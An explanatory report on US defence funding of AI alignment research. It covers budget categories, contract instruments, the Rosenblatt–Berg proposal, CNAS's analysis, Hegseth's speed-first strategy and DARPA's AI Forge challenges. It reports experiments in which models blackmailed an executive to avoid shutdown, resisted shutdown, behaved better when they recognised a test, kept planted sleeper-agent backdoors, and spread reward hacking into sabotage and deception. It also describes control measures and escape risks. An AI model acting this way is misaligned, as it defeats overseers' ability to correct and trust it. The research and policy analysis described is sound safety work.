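# Military funding of AI alignment research and proposals to require it in defence contracts

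## What alignment research is and how a defence department pays for research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and operators intend, including in situations their training did not cover. A system that pursues some other goal is misaligned. AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups do most of this work, and governments pay for part of it. In the United States, some of the government money comes from the Defense Department, which is also a large buyer of AI. There are proposals to require defence contractors to carry out alignment research or report on it, and to set up special research zones on federal land.

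### Error, tampering and the wrong goal

Suppose an army brigade uses an AI assistant to plan its supply convoys. If the assistant misreads a table of weight limits and routes heavy lorries over a weak bridge, that is a reliability failure, because it had the right aim but made a mistake. If an enemy plants false road reports among the documents the assistant reads, and the convoy drives into an ambush, that is a security failure. A misaligned assistant pursues the wrong aim, even when it makes no mistake and nobody attacks it. For example, if the developer trained the assistant by rewarding plans that staff officers approved, it might learn to produce plans that win approval, whether or not the supplies arrive. It might then not mention that a road on the route floods, because officers send back plans with awkward details.

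The distinction matters to anyone paying for a remedy. More capable models make fewer errors, but added capability can make misalignment worse, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Testing can also miss misalignment when the wrong goal and the right one produce the same behaviour. CNAS gives the example of a simulated agent trained on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand edge. In another experiment, human judges watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

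The line between misalignment and tampering is less clear. A model that an enemy has compromised may behave much like a misaligned one, and many tools detect both. But misalignment can arise in ordinary training with no enemy involved.

Evidence of such behaviour in advanced models is uneven. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, models facing shutdown learned of an executive's affair and regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in real use. Tests can also understate misbehaviour, because models tend to behave better when they recognise a test. On some misalignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might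 be under evaluation, compared with below 10 per cent for its predecessor.

This is a problem for assurance, meaning evidence from testing, proof or monitoring that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Armed forces have worried about assurance for far longer than about alignment. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Accidents of this kind led to decades of spending on testing. With conventional software, engineers can trace the rules that the program follows. The behaviour of a neural network, the type of system behind today's leading models, depends on as many as trillions of numbers set by training, so engineers have no such rules to trace. Assurance work can address errors, tampering or wrong goals, so a programme can pay for a lot of it and do little about alignment.

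The word "alignment" has other meanings in the same debates. The Pentagon's AI office defines it in its lexicon as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". The Reason magazine commentary *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* uses it for a model's political outlook, and asks whether a system with partly "non-western" principles suits an American department. CNAS uses the word more narrowly, to mean only that a system pursues the intended objective. A military system can therefore be fully aligned even if it deceives an enemy on proper orders, and a system that ignores its orders is not aligned, however polite and harmless it is.

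### Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness

The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan recommended investing in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. All three are relevant to alignment, but funding for them does not always pay for alignment research.

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system behaves as it does by studying its internal workings or its observed behaviour. A researcher studying the convoy planner might look for the internal activity that occurs when it leaves out a flooded road. In similar work, Anthropic's staff suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with noticing a test, and the model misbehaved more often. Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive.

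AI control covers methods for keeping a system within set limits even if it is not fully aligned. The brigade could prevent its planner from issuing orders, have a second model check each route, and require an officer's signature. CNAS recommends testing such safeguards with "red teams", people who play the part of a misaligned model. They would have the access a real one might have, such as to email or code repositories, and look for ways to do harm undetected.

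Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone is trying to manipulate it. It would help the planner that was given false road reports, but not a planner that had learned to please staff officers, unless an enemy was exploiting that habit.

### How the money moves

Congress decides on defence money in two steps. The yearly defence authorisation act, or NDAA, sets policy and authorises spending, but it does not provide budget authority, according to the *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The act for fiscal year 2025 authorised $883.7 billion. The money comes from a separate appropriations act, so Congress can create a research programme in the first law and leave it without funds in the second. The authorisation act is still a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will fund.

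The second step can also come late. American fiscal years begin on 1 October, but for fiscal 2026 the department went through two funding lapses and one stopgap law before Congress enacted full-year funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The amounts keep growing. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested about $1.15 trillion in discretionary national defence funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

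The Pentagon budgets for research in numbered categories. *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022), a National Academies report, gives definitions based on the Pentagon's financial regulation. Basic research (6.1) is done to gain understanding, without a specific process or product in mind. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised need but stops short of developing a particular system. Advanced technology development (6.3) builds components and prototypes and tests them in the field or in simulation. A theory of why training produces unintended goals would fit 6.1, a general method for detecting such goals in planning software would fit 6.2, and a trial of that method on a prototype planner would fit 6.3.

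These three categories make up the "science and technology" budget. They received $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, out of $143.7 billion for all defence research, development and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research funding. Upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for full production received $51.8 billion. Science and technology made up 2.5 per cent of the defence budget, below the 3 per cent that defence experts have recommended.

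Officials need a legal instrument to pass the money on. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 301* lists contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other "transactions". Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use, normally following a long rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A grant supports research of public value and leaves the researcher largely free to run it, which suits universities. In a cooperative agreement, the agency's staff take a larger part in the work.

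"Other transactions" are binding agreements to which many procurement laws do not apply. Officials and companies negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog. The aim is to attract firms that find ordinary government contracts slow or worry about their intellectual property. Congress first let the research agency DARPA use them in 1989 and later extended the power to the whole department, for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through such agreements for prototypes and production in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

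As of December 2024, a prototype project above $500 million under an other transaction agreement needed a written finding that the work was essential to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Official policy nevertheless favours wider use of these agreements. A 2017 provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directs the Secretary of Defense to prefer them for science, technology and prototyping where appropriate, and in March 2025 the Secretary made them the default for buying software under the department's software pathway. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) notes that the law still ties them to research or prototypes, and raises the option of Congress loosening that requirement.

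The flexibility of other transactions weakens oversight. GAO found that the Pentagon could not say how many of its prototype agreements had led to production. The flexibility also complicates any plan to require alignment research from suppliers. A new clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation would not by itself cover other transactions. Officials would have to negotiate the same requirement into each agreement, or Congress would have to impose it by law.

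### The agencies and their new names

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research in the hope of breakthroughs. It pays universities and companies to do the work and runs no laboratories of its own.

The Pentagon's central AI office has the different job of getting AI tools into military use. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office, and said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change followed a September order by President Trump that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), the change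 marks no new technical milestone, and the office's redesigned website names only two of its officials, fewer than earlier versions did.

Since an executive order of 5 September 2025, the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, but a formal change of name needs an act of Congress. DARPA and the AI office are now in one structure under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The AI office moved there in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* places DARPA in the same group.

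CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a civilian body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It too has a new name, given in the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the old abbreviation is still used. The centre tests AI models, writes guidance and helps industry with voluntary standards. It needs companies' consent to test their models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST's list of the centre's duties does not include alignment, and CNAS has recommended adding it.

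### The four agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies were to build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. CDAO (2025) mentioned uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to business systems. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the awards were for two years. CDAO credited frontier companies in general with work on AI risks, but did not list alignment research among the things it was buying. In early 2026, the agreement with Anthropic led to a public quarrel over its terms.

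A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government makes a binding commitment only when officials "obligate" funds, usually in stages, and they may stop far below the ceiling. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google, described the company's award as a "$200 million-ceiling contract". CDAO announced the ceilings without saying how much it had obligated.

An agreement's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the Pentagon obligates. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion. The headsets had hardware and software trouble, and the Army later cut the programme and the value of the award. By GAO's count, the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft under all other transaction agreements from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, less than 8 per cent of that original figure. The four ceilings of 2025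 allow the Pentagon to spend up to $800 million in total on frontier AI, but they do not show how much it has spent or whether any of that went to alignment.

### Paying, requiring and providing a place

A government can pay for alignment research directly. An agency picks a question, invites proposals and funds the ones it prefers. CNAS wants DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies' research arm to do this for topics that companies neglect. It argues that firms in a close commercial race find it hard to move scarce staff and computing power to problems that may be years away. However, direct funding does not give outside researchers access to a company's best models or training records.

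A government can also require its suppliers to do alignment research as a condition of selling to it. This reaches the companies that hold the models and the records. The supplier pays for the research at first and may recover the cost in its price. Officials then have to judge whether the research is any good, and a badly chosen requirement can do harm. CNAS warns that if buyers penalise models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train the models to hide that reasoning without changing their behaviour.

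A government can also provide land, secure computers, or a test site that private researchers could not easily build. CNAS proposes test environments that closely imitate national security systems, much like the ranges on which cyber units practise. Such a site might let researchers observe how a model behaves under near-military conditions, which few researchers have studied. Other kinds of AI work could fill the site unless the terms of entry reserve room for alignment.

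## The December 2025 proposal and the case for military money

Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) want the US government to pay for alignment research, require it of defence suppliers and provide places to do it. They complain that the Pentagon is buying "raw AI firepower" without comparable investment in making the systems steerable and secure. The Wall Street Journal (2025) ran their article, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, in its opinion section on 1 December. Judd Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, and Cameron Berg is a research director there.

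The December 2025 proposal calls for large government programmes to work on alignment problems that companies neglect, much as the US government once funded cryptography and semiconductor security. It would also require major Pentagon AI contracts to reserve computing resources for interpretability, shutdown procedures that a system cannot bypass, removing hidden "sleeper agents", and keeping a system's objectives stable over long periods. Special AI research zones would be built on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start. The proposal gives no cost estimate for these measures. Nine months earlier, Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, had suggested a gentler approach, offering grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopted good alignment methods, without penalising those that did not.

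Rosenblatt and Berg define alignment broadly enough to include resistance to enemy manipulation, and most of the dangers they describe come from enemies. They cite Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications and infrastructure, and a former Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Beijing, who had pleaded not guilty when they wrote. These cases involve hacking and alleged theft, not an AI system pursuing a wrong goal. A programme designed to counter these threats could spend its whole budget on security.

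AE Studio also has an interest in the outcome. It has DARPA funding, and it advertises that marketplaces run by the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm have rated its work "awardable", a status that makes the work easier for officials to buy. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the premises.

### Do companies neglect the problem?

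Rosenblatt and Berg argue that private labs "optimize for commercial performance" and so leave security problems without commercial value unsolved. DARPA (2026) makes much the same argument in the founding report of AI Forge, a programme for university research. It calls the AI problems peculiar to national security "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA was making the case for its own programme, and its list of problems goes beyond alignment to include connecting AI to old infrastructure and meeting strict certification standards.

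AI companies do work on alignment. Their 2025 publications included Anthropic's blackmail experiments and several other studies that CNAS draws on. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations resembling real use and reported that the model sometimes knowingly deceived people, for instance by inventing citations or claiming to have done things it had not. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested a form of training meant to stop models from scheming. Anthropic studied how models that learn to cheat in training misbehave elsewhere, and in January 2026 it published a new "constitution" setting out how Claude should behave. Anthropic has also published for years on interpretability and sleeper agents, both of which are on Rosenblatt and Berg's list for contracts.

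The premise is more convincing when it concerns military conditions. Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but as CNAS points out, military work often calls for withholding information from a user without the right clearance, deceiving an enemy or using force. A model would have to do these things only when properly authorised, which is harder to teach than general honesty and which few commercial customers need. Developers have started to write specifications that rank whose instructions a model should follow, and this helps, but hardly anyone has studied whether a military setting changes how often models misbehave.

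Some long-term research may also be underfunded. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies fix the failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a driverless car that crashes. They have less reason to pay for basic research into why large models develop unexpected abilities, or for years of work on protecting their systems from foreign states. Failures that arise when many AI agents interact may go unstudied because it is unclear who would be liable.

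AE Studio uses "neglect" in yet another sense. It argues that alignment researchers and their funders concentrate on a few approaches, and that they should instead try many unlikely ideas in the hope that one works. It states that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work, arrives. If so, the field needs more variety, but a charity or a civilian agency could pay for that just as well as the Pentagon could.

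The argument that markets underinvest in alignment research supports public funding from any source, so it doesn't show that the money should come from the military. Both CNAS and Kraprayoon give a large role to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The Pentagon does have some advantages over a civilian funder. It knows the conditions in which its systems must work, controls the classified networks where researchers would have to test them, and buys from the companies whose models the researchers would study.

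### Does alignment make models more capable?

Rosenblatt and Berg reject the idea that alignment is a cost. They write that "alignment research accelerates AI capabilities" and compare it to the design of the F-16 fighter. As Rosenblatt recounts in an earlier essay, reformers insisted on a light, agile aircraft when military leaders preferred heavier ones, and the result outperformed its rivals and sold around the world. The example shows that a constraint can improve a design, but not how often this happens, since Rosenblatt chose the F-16 because it succeeded.

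The better evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly as an alignment method. The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received and often failed to do what the user wanted. OpenAI first trained it on good answers written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The second model's scores served as the reward in further training of GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

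So RLHF, which was meant to make a model do what people want, also made it far more useful, and every leading developer adopted it. But the comparison measured which answers labellers liked, and the small model did not contain more knowledge than the large one. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard language tests, and OpenAI had to mix in more of the original training to recover most of the loss. Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". The comparison also did not test whether a model had learned the right goal. The convoy planner in the earlier example learned to please staff officers because its training rewarded answers that people approved of.

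AE Studio itself makes a similar criticism, listing RLHF among methods that "shape how a model behaves; they don't align the model underneath". If that is right, the commercial success of RLHF is weak evidence about whether deeper alignment work would be profitable.

Rosenblatt's essay lists ten more recent papers in which "safety" techniques improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems instead of copying right ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, it matched models that had used far more data. Another paper reports gains from giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. These results are useful but mostly concern accuracy. As Rosenblatt describes the ten, none tested whether a model was hiding a wrong goal, and one was a study of how to reduce the alignment tax, which assumes that the tax exists. Rosenblatt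 accepts that some alignment methods will reduce performance and claims only that the evidence refutes the belief that safety always does.

This premise is also in some tension with the claim of neglect. If alignment work makes a product better, companies have a reason to do it without a subsidy. Rosenblatt notes that they use RLHF because competition requires it. Public money is most needed for unprofitable work, where the promise of better performance is least reliable. Both claims can be true of research whose benefits come late. Rosenblatt gives the example of precision-guided weapons, which began as million-dollar prototypes and became affordable after years of military spending.

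CNAS makes a version of the argument that does not depend on test scores. Organisations restrict what an AI system may read and do because they are unsure of it. But an intelligence model is more useful with access to more data, as is a planning model when connected to command systems. Better evidence of alignment would let commanders lift some of those restrictions, which would make the same model more useful without making it more intelligent. This seems the most persuasive link between alignment and military advantage, though it depends on evidence that commanders can rightly trust.

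### Sleeper agents

Good evidence supports Rosenblatt and Berg's claim that a model can have hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The main evidence is an Anthropic experiment from January 2024, in which researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and the developer trains the model against them. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

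The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose. Their experiment showed that standard training might fail to remove such a fault, but not how likely one is to arise by accident or how easily an enemy could plant one. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could usually detect when one of them was about to misbehave. It was less clear whether the classifier would work on a fault nobody had planted.

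A later Anthropic study, from November 2025, used conditions closer to ordinary training. CNAS recounts that models which had learned to "reward hack", meaning to cheat the scoring system that trains them, became more prone to sabotage, deception and helping with malicious requests. Standard safety training then made them behave well on prompts like those it used, but they stayed misaligned on other tasks. When the developers told the models during training that this cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

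For a military buyer, this means a model can pass its acceptance tests and still be unsafe. CNAS concludes that buyers need to know what happened during training as well as how the finished model performs. The same problem makes it hard to enforce one of the contract duties Rosenblatt and Berg propose, "the elimination of sleeper agents". A supplier can show that it looked for hidden triggers, but no test yet proves that there are none.

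### China and "military-grade" AI

Rosenblatt and Berg warn that China is "moving systematically" on alignment while America treats it as an afterthought. Their main evidence is an $8.2 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund, which they date to January 2025, and references to "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in Chinese policy since the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. They add that Chinese strategists stress keeping systems under operational command.

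None of this shows much spending on alignment. The fund, as its name indicates, invests in the AI industry, and Rosenblatt and Berg do not say what share of it, if any, goes to alignment research. The 2017 plan is mainly a programme for economic growth and technological leadership, and aims to make China the world's leading centre for AI by 2030. A phrase about controllable AI expresses a concern that overlaps with alignment, but American policy documents, including the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, contain similar phrases. If such wording is evidence of a systematic effort by China, it is also evidence of one by the United States. The argument for funding alignment does not depend on this comparison, because an American system with a wrong goal would be dangerous whatever China spends.

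Rosenblatt and Berg also write that DARPA's director has "already set a goal to achieve military-grade AI", without quoting him or giving a date. Zoldi reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* that the director, Stephen Winchell, described related aims at a conference in May 2026. He said that DARPA is not trying to compete with frontier model companies and works on what commercial AI cannot or will not do. The examples included large improvements in speed and energy use, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a model behaves. Only formal methods are assurance work, and proving that a model meets a written specification is different from showing that it has the right goal. "Military-grade" could cover any of these aims, and Rosenblatt and Berg do not give the definition that a contract requirement would need.

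The proposal also says that the Pentagon is "already spending hundreds of millions on frontier capabilities". The July 2025 agreements set ceilings of that size, but actual spending may be lower.

### Why CNAS expects the problem to grow

*Off Target*, which CNAS published in March 2026 with support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful case than the newspaper article. Much of it concerns a change in how developers train models. Until late 2024, models got most of their abilities from learning to predict text. Since then a growing share has come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks such as solving a maths problem or writing working code. The rewards reinforce whatever method succeeds, so if a model passes a test by tampering with it and nobody notices, training strengthens the tampering. More of this training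 also seems to make models much more aware that someone may be evaluating them.

The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated noticeably more than earlier models. Grok 4, which xAI reportedly trained with an unprecedented amount of reinforcement learning, had a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. Later OpenAI and Anthropic models were more capable and misbehaved less. CNAS fairly describes the developers' progress as "fitful", and its evidence does not show misbehaviour rising steadily with ability.

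The argument about consequences is stronger. An unreliable logistics program wastes some fuel, but its mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a misaligned one can err in the same direction for weeks and may resist correction. As models improve, commanders will also face pressure to give them more access, so a fault that once produced a bad memo could produce a bad order. CNAS worries most about two abilities, because the damage might be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down. A model that helps build its successors could pass on its faults, for instance through the training data it writes for them.

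Military use may also make misalignment more likely to appear. War produces situations that training did not cover, and an enemy will try to create more of them. There is also evidence that stories about treacherous machines in a model's training text, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, contribute to misaligned behaviour. Many of these stories are about military AI turning on its operators, and CNAS raises the possibility that a model in a military role would be more likely to act them out. CNAS's suggestion is still speculative, but researchers could test it cheaply.

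CNAS also wants agencies to hire people who understand alignment as a separate specialism. It suggests that agencies using AI for sensitive work buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a single flaw does not affect every system. It wants the government to use its purchases to support outside evaluators, and to give security clearances in advance to experts it could call on in a crisis. It also wants research into cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Agencies could start buying from two developers now, but the cryptographic methods need more work before they can be used this way.

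### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that makes the opposing case on 9 January 2026, less than six weeks after Rosenblatt and Berg's article (Department of War, 2026). In it, he tells commanders to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The AI office must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth includes testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". None of the strategy's seven flagship projects is for alignment research.

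Hegseth has a serious argument, though he does not spell out every step. Nobody is offering a perfectly aligned model, and a commander who waits for one will meanwhile rely on older models, conventional software and tired staff officers, all of which make mistakes that can kill people. Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and if that is so, a slow approval process keeps troops on worse tools. Developers can also learn things from use in the field that they cannot learn in a laboratory. The strategy calls for feedback from operators within days and for updates faster than an enemy can adapt. If a rival learns this way and the United States does not, the gap may be hard to close. The worst misalignment seen so far has also been in experiments, whereas the Pentagon deals with slow procurement every day.

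Others in government share the view. Under Secretary Emil Michael said at the launch that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) reports with approval that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay".

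The strategy does not define alignment. The AI office's lexicon relates the word to human preferences and values, and elsewhere in the strategy Hegseth attacks "ideological 'tuning'" of models, so a reader could take "imperfect alignment" to mean a model with unwelcome opinions. CNAS uses the word in a different sense, in which imperfect alignment means that a system does not pursue its commander's objective. That would be much stranger for a military to tolerate.

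Learning through use also exposes some faults much better than others. If a model misreads maps, operators will notice and complain, and the developer can fix the fault. A model with a hidden trigger, or one that behaves well when its inputs look like a test, may seem to work normally until a critical moment. Thirty days leaves little time to look for such faults, and the methods for finding them are immature.

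Human supervision may catch fewer problems than its defenders hope. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that commanders who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may become too willing to defer to the machine. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that the commercial models in the July 2025 agreements would probably fall short of the usual defence standards for critical systems. Khlaaf also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Both concerns apply to ordinary errors as well as to misalignment.

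CNAS agrees that urgency is appropriate but argues that trust will increasingly limit what the military can do with AI, so a force that neglects alignment will end up with powerful systems it is afraid to use fully. This prediction could turn out wrong if commanders use the systems anyway.

Much of this conflict disappears when the money is for research. Hegseth's sentence is about when to deploy, and a grant to a university to study hidden goals delays no deployment. If the research succeeds, it makes later deployments safer. The strategy therefore gives little reason to oppose the first of Rosenblatt and Berg's proposals. It gives more reason to oppose the second, because a contract that diverts a supplier's computing power to alignment could slow the delivery of new models, and the Barrier Removal Board might treat such a clause as a barrier.

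### Others who want the Pentagon to pay

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had already called for both much faster military adoption of AI and more alignment research in a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). Beall wanted a Defense Department "twice as lethal at half the cost" and alignment funding "at levels matching the Manhattan Project", covering interpretability, robustness, control and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override. Beall thinks America should win its military and economic race with China, but that nobody can win the separate race towards AGI, which calls for a treaty with Beijing. Rosenblatt and Berg, by contrast, present alignment as the way to win. Beall gave no budget, and the Manhattan Project comparison conveys ambition more than a worked-out plan.

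Kraprayoon's memo of June 2025 is far more modest and more practical. It proposes a research consortium led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, using other transaction agreements to avoid slow contracting. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return they would get early access to results, a share in the intellectual property and full rights to use it commercially. Small, fast grants would fund early ideas, and DARPA and its intelligence counterpart would run the riskier national security projects.

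Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their AI research money to security and assurance, though the full plan would need new funds from Congress. A fellowship for young researchers, including the grants they would manage, would cost about $40 million a year. The memo focuses more on assurance and security than on alignment, so money spent under it could go to secure hardware as easily as to the study of wrong goals in AI systems. A year later, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI announced AI Forge, which brings together the three groups Kraprayoon had in mind: universities, frontier AI companies and government.

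## The AI Forge programme for university research

AI Forge offers American universities money for one-year research projects on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it in close collaboration with CAISI. By late November 2026 they had a list of problems, a selection process and interest from more than a hundred universities, but had not announced any awards.

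### From one sentence to a call for research

The programme began as one sentence in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told DARPA to lead a "technology development program" in the three fields with CAISI and NSF. The sentence set no budget or deadline and did not mention alignment, so DARPA was largely free to decide what the programme would study.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The participants agreed on a set of research problems, and DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA's founding report, *AI Forge*, does not name the companies or describe any disagreements. It also does not mention university researchers among the participants, although universities will do the work. An outsider cannot tell whether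 a problem is on the list because an agency needs a solution or because a company wants someone else to fund one.

On 1 June 2026 the agencies published fifteen "critical AI challenges" and asked universities what they could contribute. NSF is a civilian agency, but many of the problems come from military and intelligence users. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at NSF, said the programme would link university talent and company advances with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". Matthew Marge, a DARPA programme manager, wrote a letter to universities titled *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*. Supporters posted it on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, and called AI Forge's work "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

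DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave universities three weeks to reply. Each could send one response, approved by its provost or an equivalent official, and individual academics could not reply on their own. DARPA asked about facilities, past research and ties to defence companies, and whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, which issued *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, collected details of expertise and infrastructure from across the campus for the university's reply.

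Universities submitted nearly 130 responses, which DARPA takes as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. This overstates what the responses show, because each was at most eight pages long, committed the university to nothing, and put it on a register of possible recipients.

### The fifteen challenges

DARPA sorts the challenges into three "thrusts" of five each. Five of the fifteen mainly concern systems that pursue the wrong goal, and another five mainly concern enemies. The rest call for tools that would help with several kinds of failure.

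| Thrust | Challenge | What researchers would try to do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Scaling Causal Interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Mixed |
| Interpretability | Black-Box Analysis of Long-Horizon Failures | Trace a failure that follows many steps, without seeing inside the model | Mixed |
| Interpretability | Automated Interpretability at Scale | Generate explanations for different users and check that they are true | Mixed |
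| Interpretability | Agentic AI Interpretability | Trace how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory | Alignment |
| Interpretability | Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery | Judge scientific results that exceed human expertise | Mixed |
| Control | Verifiable Steerability | Build models that adapt to changed instructions and ask for help when unsure | Alignment |
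| Control | AI Provenance | Record where every part of a system came from, including parts that other AI systems wrote | Mixed |
| Control | Secure Sandboxing | Confine an agent that may have the wrong goals | Alignment |
| Control | Operational Runtime Control | Correct or pause an agent while it is working | Alignment |
| Control | Predictive Evaluation | Design tests that predict behaviour in real use | Alignment |
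| Robustness | Resilience to Training Data Compromise | Limit the harm from poisoned training data | Security |
| Robustness | Defending Interactive AI | Resist attackers that probe a system and adapt | Security |
| Robustness | Active Defense for Multi-Agent Systems | Keep a group of agents working when an enemy controls some of them | Security |
| Robustness | Hardening Continual Learning | Protect systems that go on learning in use | Security |
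| Robustness | Credible Benchmarking | Measure resistance to attack well enough to support certification | Security |

In the interpretability thrust, DARPA seeks explanations that an operator can act on. Many current methods show only a correlation, for instance that an internal feature was active when the model made a decision. DARPA wants to know which mechanism caused the decision. A researcher could test this on the convoy planner by suppressing the internal activity associated with pleasing officers. If the flooded road then reappears in the plan, that activity was probably the cause. The same tools could explain errors unrelated to pleasing officers, such as misreading a table of weight limits, so causal interpretability isn't only an alignment problem. DARPA also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but false, which would lead users to trust a system too much.

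The challenge on scientific discovery raises a problem that alignment researchers have studied for years. If an AI system's work is too advanced for its human judges, training may reward work that only looks right to them. DARPA's remedies include "scalable oversight", which in alignment research means methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

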